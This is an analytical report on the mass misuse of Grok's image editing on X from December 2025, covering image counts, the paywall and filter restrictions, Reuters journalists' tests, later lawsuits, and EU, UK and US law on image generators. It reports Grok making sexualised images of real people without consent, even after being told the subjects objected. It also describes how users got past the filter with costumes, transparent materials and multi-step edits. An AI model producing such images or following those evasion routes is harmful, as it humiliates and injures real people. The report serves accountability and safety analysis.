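xAI did nearly the opposite of staging when it brought photo editing to X. It opened Grok's image features to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026), and began restricting them in January, after people had used them to make sexual pictures of others in huge numbers. Because Grok posted many of these pictures as public replies, outsiders could count them before and after the restrictions. This makes Grok the best-documented case of a company adding safeguards to an image generator already in wide use.

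### Two restrictions in a week

Grok.com had offered a "Spicy" mode for adult content, including full nudity, since August 2025. During December, X users increasingly asked Grok's public account to undress people, according to the timeline in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics. On December 29, X offered users a feature for altering real photographs, the news site Newswav reported.

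Use rose sharply two days later, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images posted by Grok's account in the nine days from December 31, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

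The first restriction was a paywall. From January 9 (January 8 in some accounts), only paying users could get pictures by tagging @grok in a post. The paywall had a large gap from the start. The Verge's *The latest on Grok’s gross AI deepfakes problem* (2026) noted that any X user could still use Grok's other editing tools.

On January 14, X announced the second restriction, technical measures to stop the @grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. "The filter" here means those measures, whatever they were.

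Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok soon after the announcement, and the British regulator Ofcom called it a welcome development. There was still very little independent evidence of what the filter did.

### Three million images or 1.8 million?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok had made between December 29 and January 8. It counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results:

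| | In the sample | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images, adults and children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images, likely children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The second total is much less certain than its five digits suggest. A count of rare cases in a random sample typically varies by about its own square root, and each picture in the sample stands for about 231 on X. The usual 95% range is therefore:

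(101 ± 1.96 × √101) × 231 ≈ 19,000 to 28,000

Chance matters far less for the larger total, which it would shift by only about 30,000 either way.

Classification errors could matter more than chance. CCDH used AI to help classify the pictures, and the sample contained almost 12,900 sexualised images that it did not classify as showing children. If its method mistook one sexualised adult in 200 for a child, that would account for about 64 of the 101 cases. It could also have missed teenagers who looked older. Human checks make a large difference to counts like these. When Fontana and colleagues later looked for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) on X, their AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526.

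The New York Times reached a lower, deliberately cautious estimate that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images (41%) were sexualised pictures of women. It used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images Grok had posted from January 1 to January 7 and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand.

Much of the gap between the two totals exists because the Times left out men and children. In an AI Forensics sample from the same period, 81% of the people in minimal attire were women. If the same proportion held for CCDH's three million images, about 2.4 million would show women, and the Times's stricter test of what counts as sexual would explain most of the remaining difference of 600,000. However, the Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH's figure for women was almost two million,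 which, if correct, would nearly match the Times's estimate.

Both totals could include pictures of invented people and of users who asked for a swimsuit picture of themselves, so neither is a count of NCII. Many of the pictures probably did show someone other than the user, since AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning @grok were replies to someone else's post, but nobody checked whether the people in the millions of pictures had consented.

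The researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images in those weeks were sexualised, according to TechSpot. Estimates for the same fortnight range from 41% to 85%, so comparing one group's figure from before the restrictions with another group's figure from afterwards could show almost any effect.

### What changed on X

AI Forensics avoided this problem by measuring the same thing twice. Its first report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), covers about 20,000 images that Grok posted between December 25 and January 1, which the group collected without searching for any particular content. Someone was in minimal attire in 53% of them. By January 13–14 the share had fallen below 10%.

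AI Forensics gives no sample size for the second figure, but the fall is so large that even 200 images would have been enough to rule out chance.

The filter's start is harder to date. The share had already fallen by January 14, when X announced the filter, so X had probably switched on at least part of it earlier. Horvath, reporting for NBC News in January, also found that the reply account had become available only to paying customers and seemed to have stopped making sexualised deepfakes. A researcher who took January 14 as the filter's start date would have attributed some of the filter's effect to the paywall.

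The fall in images of minimal attire also somewhat overstates how much protection the restrictions gave. After the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. A count of minimal attire might leave out these images, though a woman shown in a leotard without her consent may find it almost as humiliating as a bikini.

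### Separating the paywall from the filter

A paywall and a filter should affect Grok's output differently. A paywall reduces the number of people who can make pictures. If paying users want the same things as everyone else, the total number of pictures falls but the sexualised share stays the same. A filter lowers both the total and the share.

AI Forensics found that verified users, meaning those with a paid badge, had made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. This makes it possible to ask whether the paywall alone could have brought the share in minimal attire down from 53% to 10%. Let v be the share among verified users' images before the change and u the share among everyone else's:

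0.53 = 0.22 × v + 0.78 × u

For the paywall to explain the whole fall, v would have to be 0.10 already, which makes u about 0.65. Such pictures would then have made up more than six times as large a share of non-paying users' images as of paying users' images. That is possible but seems unlikely. AI Forensics could check by splitting its December sample into verified and unverified users.

It is more likely that the filter caused most of the fall in the share. If it worked by blocking pictures, it must have blocked about 90% of those showing minimal attire to bring their share from 53% to 10%, because each blocked picture also shrinks the total. The following table uses that rate and assumes that verified users behaved like everyone else, that nobody new subscribed, and that the filter blocked nothing harmless:

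| Hypothetical case | Images from @grok | In minimal attire |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100 | 53 |
| Paywall only | 22 | 12 |
| Filter only | 52 | 5 |
| Both | 11 | 1 |

On these assumptions, either restriction alone would have prevented most of the pictures, and the filter would have prevented more than the paywall. How much credit each deserves depends on which one comes first. The filter would have prevented 48 pictures without a paywall, but only 11 more with one already in place.

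The real numbers will differ from those in the table. The Times reported that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images but gave no figure for the days after it. If many of the heaviest users subscribed to continue, the paywall prevented fewer images than the table suggests.

### Is a paywall a safeguard?

A paywall can reduce harm by deterring people who would make a sexual fake on a whim but wouldn't pay to do it. There must have been many of them in January 2026, since Grok was free and making such fakes had become a widespread joke. A paywall can also make the remaining users easier to trace.

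A paywall blocks harmless requests as readily as harmful ones. If paying users had the same habits as everyone else, it would have stopped 37 harmless pictures for every 41 in minimal attire. Its recall and over-refusal rate would both have been 78%, no better than turning people away at random.

A paywall also leaves the worst requests available to anyone who pays. Futurism (2026) pointed out that paying users could still use Grok to undress people when the paywall began, while the web version still made far more graphic pictures for free. AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability". X may not have intended the paywall as its final answer, since the filter followed within days, but the criticism is fair for any company that stops at a paywall.

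Being able to trace users helps only if X acts on the information. Fontana and colleagues found 839 users behind the 1,526 conversations they confirmed as NCII in February and March. Nine accounts were responsible for 20.3% of those cases, or about 310. If X had closed each of the nine after its fifth case in the sample, it would have prevented about 265 cases, unless the users came back with new accounts. These accounts had posted their requests in public, and if the paywall still applied, X also had their payment details.

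### Nine reporters and a chatbot

Between January 14 and 16, nine journalists in the US and the UK tested whether Grok would still comply with plain requests. They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked the chatbot to put the person in a sexual or humiliating pose. They also told it made-up stories in which the person had not consented. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* reported the findings in February, and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the details.

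Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of the 55 tests. In 31 of those, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the picture would be used to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child and asked for a more outrageous pose to embarrass him, and Grok produced the image.

On January 27–28, after asking xAI for comment, Reuters ran 43 more tests and got sexualised images in 29, or 67%, down from 82% in the earlier tests. Reuters was right not to treat this fall as an improvement, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 10% to 16% of the time, depending on the statistical test. The results are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 30 percentage points. Even that range is too narrow, because the same nine people ran all the tests and some requests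 followed on from earlier ones.

Grok gave no sexualised image in 24 of the 98 tests, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those 24. In others it gave no reply, showed an error message or drew somebody else. Safeguards may have caused some of those failures, and ordinary faults others.

These results are consistent with the fall that AI Forensics measured. The reporters noted that Grok's public account no longer produced the same flood of images. They tested the chatbot, while X's main promise covered public posts, so their test shows that the restriction was narrow, not that it failed where it applied. A random sample of posts also measures what people are making, while a test measures what happens when someone asks. If few people asked, the sample figure could be close to zero while the test figure stayed at 82%.

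The comparison with other companies is the most damaging part of the test. The reporters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every one. Existing systems were therefore well able to refuse a plain request to sexualise someone who has not consented, yet Grok failed even when the user made no attempt to disguise the request. The result doesn't show that the rivals would refuse a reworded request, and the reporters didn't test how many harmless edits they refuse.

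The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok did not produce any. Other people got both from Grok's website and app. In January, AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it appeared to show minors, and AI Forensics reported that material to the French authorities. It is unclear how typical those conversations were, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for all users, but they show that the website and app allowed much worse pictures than the public account did.

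### From February to June

Fontana and colleagues based their figure of about 3% on 50,041 conversations between February 19 and March 27 in which Grok's public account had made an image. All of these conversations came after both restrictions. The researchers say they can't tell whether or how the rate had changed, because they have no comparable data from December.

Their data show that NCII still appeared throughout the five weeks, in a few per cent of image conversations on most days and slightly over 6% on the worst day.

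The kinds of request also suggest that the filter recognised bikinis and users had learned to ask for something else. Only 5.2% of the abusive conversations included a request to replace someone's clothes with swimwear, which X had named in its announcement. More than half involved a sexualised outfit of some kind, such as a bunny or maid costume, and 14.7% involved a change of material, often to make clothes transparent. Some users uploaded a second photograph, showing a costume, and asked Grok to transfer it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody sorted the December requests in the same way, and the category for sexualised outfits can include bikinis.

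Most of the abusive conversations combined at least two kinds of change. A user might ask Grok to open a shirt, then to alter the pose. Each request can look harmless by itself, so a filter that checks one message at a time is badly suited to catching this abuse. Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the whole conversation, including the original photograph and the finished picture.

There is less evidence about the website. WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reports that explicit images and videos of well-known women were on Grok.com in June. They became unavailable after WIRED contacted the companies. In April, X had responded to an NBC report that people were still making such deepfakes by saying that it strictly prohibited them.

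WIRED's finding is better evidence about how well xAI removes images than about what Grok can generate. A picture still online in June could date from before a filter improved, and a search for bad examples can't show how common they are. But these pictures were on the company's own website and showed some of the most recognisable people in the world. If xAI didn't find them before reporters did, it is hard to be confident that it would find a fake of a private individual.

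### Can these figures be read as a trend?

Set out in order of date, the results look as if they might form one:

| 2025–26 | Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 25–Jan 1 | AI Forensics | Images on X with someone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Dec 29–Jan 8 | CCDH | Sexualised images of anyone on X | 65% |
| Jan 1–7 | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women on X | At least 41% |
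| Jan 13–14 | AI Forensics | Images on X with someone in minimal attire | Under 10% |
| Jan 14–16 | Reuters | Test requests to the chatbot that succeeded | 82% |
| Jan 27–28 | Reuters | Test requests to the chatbot that succeeded | 67% |
| Feb 19–Mar 27 | Fontana and colleagues | Image conversations on X in which a user requested and got NCII | 3% |

Only the two AI Forensics rows, which are about two weeks apart, support a before-and-after comparison on X. CCDH's 65% and the 3% from Fontana and colleagues cover different kinds of images, since an invented woman in a swimsuit counts towards only the first, so the difference between them doesn't show that the restrictions removed 95% of the abuse.

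Other things besides the restrictions also changed in those two weeks. Musk's picture had helped start a craze, and crazes tend to fade. On January 3 he warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. French authorities and others opened investigations. Some users may have stopped asking for images because they were bored or frightened.

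Counting requests as well as pictures would help separate these explanations. If people kept asking for bikinis and Grok stopped making them, the filter was responsible for the drop in pictures, but it was less responsible if requests also fell. AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests in its first period but published no matching count for mid-January. The best substitute is the Times's observation that Grok was ignoring requests for bikinis, which means that some people were still asking.

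Displacement is the hardest effect to measure. People blocked by the paywall or filter on X could use Grok's website or app to make a more explicit picture in private. This may have reduced harm if they kept the picture to themselves, because the public replies on X had humiliated victims in front of everyone reading the thread, but it may have left victims worse off if the picture was posted elsewhere. No outside count covers private use of the website and app, so nobody outside the company knows how many people moved.

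The restrictions almost certainly reduced the number of sexualised pictures that Grok posted publicly on X, probably by a great deal, and the filter probably did more than the paywall to change what those pictures showed. It is unknown whether the restrictions reduced the total number of fakes. The company could answer much of this by publishing daily counts of requests and images from its logs for each route, split by paying and non-paying users. So far it has made independent study harder. Fontana and colleagues applied for official access to X's data in late 2025, before these events, and X refused.

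### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, both Democrats, sued several of Musk's companies over Grok. Musk had merged xAI into SpaceX that February, according to the broadcaster KQED, so the defendants include SpaceX as well as X Corp. Nothing in either complaint has yet been proved in court.

Both states rely on consumer protection law. Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each violation, according to *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026). The state alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to attract users to a product that was falling behind.

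In the state's announcement, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026), Oregon accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to stop Grok from making sexual images of people without their consent. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) lists protections that Oregon says were missing or inadequate, including red-team testing before release, filters on prompts and outputs, independent evaluation, and monitoring of how users got around restrictions. The state also alleges that the January measures did not fully solve the problem.

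One of Oregon's stronger pieces of evidence concerns the removal of images. Oregon says that nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's study were still publicly accessible on X at least a week after CCDH identified them. If that refers to the 101 pictures in the sample, it means about 30. The number is small, but these images are the most serious material, and removing them doesn't require predicting what a model will draw.

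The state also points out that xAI and X together sent NCMEC 116,850 reports of suspected child exploitation in December and 220,234 in January. The increase fits the state's case but is weak evidence about Grok, because the total covers both companies and can include ordinary uploads to X, and because xAI was re-sending old reports around that time. Monthly figures for February and March, separated by company and by whether AI made the image, would be much more useful for judging the restrictions.

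The company replied that sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok. It blamed users who broke its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections earlier in the year, and that classifiers now screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and check every output. It also said it penalises accounts and notifies the police.

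That account of the users is hard to reconcile with what happened in December and January. AI Forensics found that people got their pictures with simple, direct requests, without needing to circumvent anything, and the Reuters reporters told Grok that the person in the photograph objected. The company may be more accurate about the present, or about fully explicit pictures, which the reporters never requested. It describes two layers of classifiers, which would match common practice elsewhere, but gives no recall, over-refusal rate or results from outside testers.

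A court may not have to decide how well the January restrictions worked. The states are suing under consumer protection law, so much of the argument will be about what the companies told users and what they knew at the time. The companies could lose over their December promises even if the filter has worked well ever since.

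## What rules govern the decision to release?

Neither Grok's image tool nor ChatGPT's needed outside approval before its public release. In the United States, the European Union and Britain, the developer decides when an image generator is ready. The law mostly punishes bad decisions afterwards, but since December 2, 2026, EU law has also required generators to meet a standard for sexual images when they come onto the market.

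### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The most formal part of OpenAI's decision is its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for catastrophic risks. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leadership then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. In biology, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could give a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Because the baseline year is fixed, a new model can't stay below the threshold just by adding little to what the previous model offered. OpenAI may release a model at this level only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

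OpenAI ran no extra tests under the framework for the image generator it released in March 2025. For Images 2.0, in April 2026, it wrote prompts meant to produce pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biotoxins and other dangerous substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to examine the results. The expert judged a few pictures accurate enough that they might help a novice, so OpenAI chose its safeguards as if the model had reached the High threshold.

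The evidence was limited. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts or dangerous pictures, and it doesn't report any novice trying to follow one of the pictures. But the evidence was enough to act on, since blocking some harmless biology diagrams is far less serious than helping someone make a toxin.

OpenAI collected 772 images in the forbidden category to check the filter it added. It did not publish the filter's recall, although a set that size could measure a recall of about 95% to within 1.5 percentage points.

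For Images 2.5, OpenAI adapted its language model tests. It asked the image model questions about biology and cybersecurity, had it draw its working and final answer in a picture, and marked only the answer. Neither version of the model reached the High threshold in either subject. Because a picture can contain code for someone else to type in, the cybersecurity test was an improvement on OpenAI's approach in April, when it relied on the argument that image models can't write and run code in a way that would scale up attacks.

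OpenAI kept the biological safeguards anyway. This was sensible, because the September test measured how well the model answers difficult questions, while the April test had checked directly for dangerous diagrams. A model could do poorly on the questions and still draw an accurate recipe learned from its training data.

### Sexual images have no published threshold

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) fall outside all three of the framework's categories. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defined in 2025 as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That definition suits a single catastrophe better than harm done to one victim at a time, even if the victims eventually number more than a million, as UNICEF estimates for children in 11 countries.

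OpenAI covers these harms with its usage policies, its ordinary filter tests and additional tests concerning minors. In its September test, 1.09% of hostile prompts ended with a violating image reaching the user, but OpenAI hasn't published a rate that would have delayed the release. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether the test could have changed the decision.

Other developers' frameworks have a similar gap. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also concentrates on severe dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. Under xAI's framework of August 2025, the model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, which cover subjects such as biological weapons. This limit is loose, since someone who made ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Even so, Grok would have far exceeded it if xAI had applied it to sexual images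 of real people. In January 2026, Reuters reporters got sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts.

Black Forest Labs came closer to a release test for these harms, since it waited for a final outside test of FLUX.2 before deciding whether to release the model. But it didn't publish a pass mark either, so readers can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

### Promises about child safety

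The main voluntary rules on CSAM are the "Safety by Design" principles, which the child-safety organisation Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human announced in April 2024 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI and the model-sharing site Civitai. xAI was not among them.

The companies promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, to release models only after evaluating them for child safety, and to keep looking for misuse afterwards. They also agreed to report on their progress. Only the second promise bears on release, and it is the hardest to check. The principles set no maximum failure rate, and the law in most places prevents a developer from testing directly whether its model can make CSAM. A company could therefore keep the promise even if its lawful substitute tests were very limited.

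Thorn can't fine a company that breaks its commitments. The principles also cover only children, so they don't protect an adult whose colleague makes a fake nude of them.

### When each law applies

The main statutes apply at different points between building a tool and sharing a picture:

| Law | Whom it binds | When it first applies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK offence of making or supplying nudification tools | Anyone who makes, adapts or supplies one | When someone makes the tool | 3 years in prison |
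| EU ban on AI systems for NCII and CSAM | Developers and professional users | When the system comes onto the market | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU duty to mark AI output | Developers | When the system comes onto the market | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| UK offence of creating or requesting NCII | Users | When a user makes or requests a picture | A magistrates' court sentence |
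| US Take It Down Act, criminal part | People who publish pictures | When someone publishes or threatens to publish | 2 years in prison, or 3 if the picture shows a minor |
| US Take It Down Act, removal part | Platforms | After a valid request from the victim | Civil penalties |

Only the first three can influence a release, and none of them requires a regulator to inspect the generator beforehand. A developer must judge for itself whether it complies, and may learn it was wrong only after people have been harmed.

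### What the EU ban covers

The ban is an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission did not propose it. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). That was two months after the outcry over Grok. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban starts applying on December 2.

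The full text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Article 5(1)(ba) prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing "an identifiable natural person's intimate parts", or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) does the same for CSAM, except where national law provides a defence. This exception can include testing whether a system complies with the ban.

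Taken alone, those two points could outlaw almost any capable image editor, so a further paragraph narrows them. A developer breaks the ban only in one of two cases:

1. Making such images is the system's intended purpose. This is the ordinary nudify app.
2. The system's design or abilities make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them reliably and to correct misuse that comes to light.

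The second case covers general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and Grok. It allows a company to build a model that could draw a nude of a real person, as long as its safeguards reliably stop people from getting one.

The ban applies to users only if they intend to make the forbidden material. The AI Act also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons from its definition of a "deployer". A teenager who makes a fake of a classmate at home would therefore be subject to national criminal law, while the company that supplied the tool is covered by the AI Act.

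The ban's definition of an intimate image covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, and explicit sexual activity, but excludes realistic pictures of partial nudity in which none of these is visible. Much of what Grok posted on X in January 2026 showed women in bikinis or underwear, and many of those pictures would probably have fallen outside the ban. The pictures of leotards that Grok kept producing after X's filter began would probably have fallen outside it too. The ban is much better suited to the full nudity available from Grok's website.

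The EU's definition of CSAM also depends largely on whether an image shows sexual organs or explicit conduct. A picture that puts a real child in a bikini may therefore fall outside the ban, though a national law or the developer's own policy may still forbid it.

### When is a safeguard adequate?

Most of the guidance is in recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles of an EU law. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of making the forbidden images. The assessment must account for foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical changes.

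The possible measures listed in the recital are similar to those developers already use: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse, and acting on complaints. A developer doesn't need every item. But a company that keeps control of its system, for instance by running it on a website, may also have to track and report misuse. When people find a way around the safeguards, the developer has to take reasonable steps to correct the problem.

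A regulator might apply the first condition by comparing a product with its rivals, as in the Reuters test, where three rivals declined the kind of request that Grok mostly granted. The reporters didn't ask for nudity, so those pictures might not have broken the ban. But if a similar test produced nudes, the developer could hardly argue that its safeguards matched the state of the art.

The second condition requires evidence. OpenAI's public results would not be enough by themselves, because they include no separate failure rate for the images the EU prohibits. OpenAI may have better internal figures it could show a regulator.

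The article is much less clear about how often a safeguard may fail. In OpenAI's September test, the Sunburst model produced a violating image for one of about 193 sexual prompts. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one success. Under the article's wording, a regulator could call that outcome reproducible, because a persistent user can expect to succeed eventually. The same wording would allow the developer to reply that a safeguard which stops more than 99% of hostile requests is reliable.

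The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban may resolve some of this. They are open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The most useful addition would be a testing method that specifies the number of attempts, the number of languages, and the tester's level of skill, and that covers uploaded photographs as well as text.

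The Commission's earlier guidelines on the AI Act's first set of bans also make developers responsible for not releasing a system "reasonably likely" to be used for a prohibited purpose and for guarding against foreseeable misuse, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) explains.

### Open weights and "significant technical modification"

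Open-weight models are the hardest case. Users of Stable Diffusion 1.x could switch off its filter by editing the code around the model. If that edit doesn't count as a significant change, developers can't rely on such a filter and have to build protection into the weights.

Retraining is only a slightly bigger change. Creţu and colleagues largely undid the effect of removing children from a model's training data in 16 minutes, with 1,000 pictures. If retraining on that scale also counts as insignificant, hardly any open model that draws people well could comply. Otherwise, a developer could meet the standard with a model that a moderately skilled user can quickly retrain, or that an unskilled user can download already retrained.

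Under Recital 12, what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse comes to light depends partly on whether the model was released as open source. This makes sense, since nobody can recall a downloaded file. But it gives developers some reason to prefer open release, where they can correct the least. The guidelines could counter this by calling for more testing before an open release, including a test of how well the safeguards withstand retraining.

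### Is the standard too vague?

A developer can fairly object that the ban carries very large fines but does not define "adequate", "reliably" or "significant". A large company can hire lawyers and testers to manage the uncertainty, but a small one may block every picture of a person in a swimsuit, because the ban does not penalize refusing lawful requests.

The EU replies that the ban is narrow. Under Recital 14, it applies to realistic pictures of identifiable people, excludes pictures made with consent, and requires only reasonable measures from developers who didn't set out to make a nudify tool. Recital 12 lists lawful uses, such as virtual fitting rooms and medical imaging.

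A flexible standard may also be more practical than a fixed failure rate, which would be clearer but would depend heavily on the test. OpenAI measured a failure rate of 0.87% for Images 2.0 in April and 1.64% in September, and didn't explain the difference. Under a legal limit of 1%, the same product would have passed in April and failed in September. A standard based on the state of the art can also rise as filters improve.

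This reply is convincing for hosted products, because regulators can compare them with each other and developers can repair them. It is less convincing for open-weight models, where the meaning of one undefined phrase may decide whether the release is legal. The Commission should define that phrase before it fines anyone for misinterpreting it.

### Fines and enforcement

Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.4 billion.

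For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever figure is lower. A nudify site with sales of €1 million could be fined no more than €70,000. That is reasonable for a start-up that made an honest mistake with its filters, but light for a business whose whole purpose is illegal. Removing the site from app stores, search results and payment systems would probably hurt it more. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that the Commission is already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach people through their platforms.

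Responsibility for enforcement is split. The AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and of those embedded in very large online platforms, so it is likely to handle ChatGPT and Grok. Cuatrecasas notes that the Office can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines.

National authorities would normally enforce the EU's ban on AI nudification tools against an independent app built on someone else's open model. A week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Enforcement may therefore be weakest against the tools built for abuse.

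### The general-purpose AI code and the marking duty

The EU also published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

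The safety chapter resembles OpenAI's framework. Signatories define levels of risk in advance, test their most powerful models, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report to the AI Office around the time of release. Of all the European rules, this chapter comes closest to an outside check on the release decision. It requires detailed work on four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It mentions CSAM and NCII only as examples of further risks to consider. The chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when a model's training computation exceeds a very high threshold. Many stand-alone image models probably fall below it. xAI's signature is therefore weak evidence about how the company handles sexual images.

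The duty to mark AI output applies to many more generators. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, developers must give synthetic images machine-readable marks, using methods that are as effective and robust as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that these transparency duties began on August 2, 2026, and that the Commission has published guidelines to go with a separate voluntary code on marking. Systems already on the market by August 2 had until December 2 to comply.

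Article 50's marking duty does little to prevent non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A developer could comply by marking every image and still release a tool that makes fake nudes of classmates.

### British law on nudification tools

Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it has been a crime in Britain since June 29, 2026 to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a tool for generating fake intimate images of adults. The tool can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the offence can cover an add-on file for an open model as well as a website. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Company directors and managers who consent to or connive at the offence also commit it.

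The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was for that use. The supplier's own description isn't decisive, so an app labelled a "swimwear editor" could still break the law if its advertisements show women before and after undressing. A general image editor with ordinary advertising would be less likely to break the law, even if some customers misuse it.

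Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. A British court considers safeguards only if the tool is for making intimate images, whereas the EU's second case covers general-purpose products directly. When it applies, the British test looks stricter than the EU's, because the defendant has to prove the defence and must have taken every reasonable step.

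In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on this offence. Hosting companies are not liable if they didn't know what a customer had stored and removed it promptly once they found out.

A separate offence, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers tools for making CSAM. It is broader because possessing such a tool is enough to commit it, and the maximum sentence is five years. Someone charged with possessing or supplying one can argue that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect, but having taken reasonable steps is not a defence. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* summarises the offence. As of July 2026, ministers had not brought section 72 into force.

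Other British rules apply to users and platforms. Since February 6, 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create or request an intimate image of an adult without their consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. Only magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crimes, can try it. South Korea is much harsher. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, reports prison terms there of up to seven years for creating a sexual deepfake and up to three for possessing or watching one.

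The offence of requesting an image covers people who ask others for fakes on forums such as 4chan, which the American law doesn't. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), written by two British ministers, also sets out the government's plan to make creating and requesting such images "priority offences" under the Online Safety Act. Platforms have to take active steps against content in this class instead of waiting for complaints. The government also proposed a 48-hour deadline for removing reported images, according to *Non-consensual intimate images*, an article from the law firm JMW.

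### American law acts after the harm

The Take It Down Act sets no conditions for releasing an image generator. Its 48-hour removal deadline has been in force since May 2026, and its criminal part applies to people who publish sexual images without consent or threaten to. That part covers an AI-made picture only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from a real one, so it doesn't cover an obvious cartoon.

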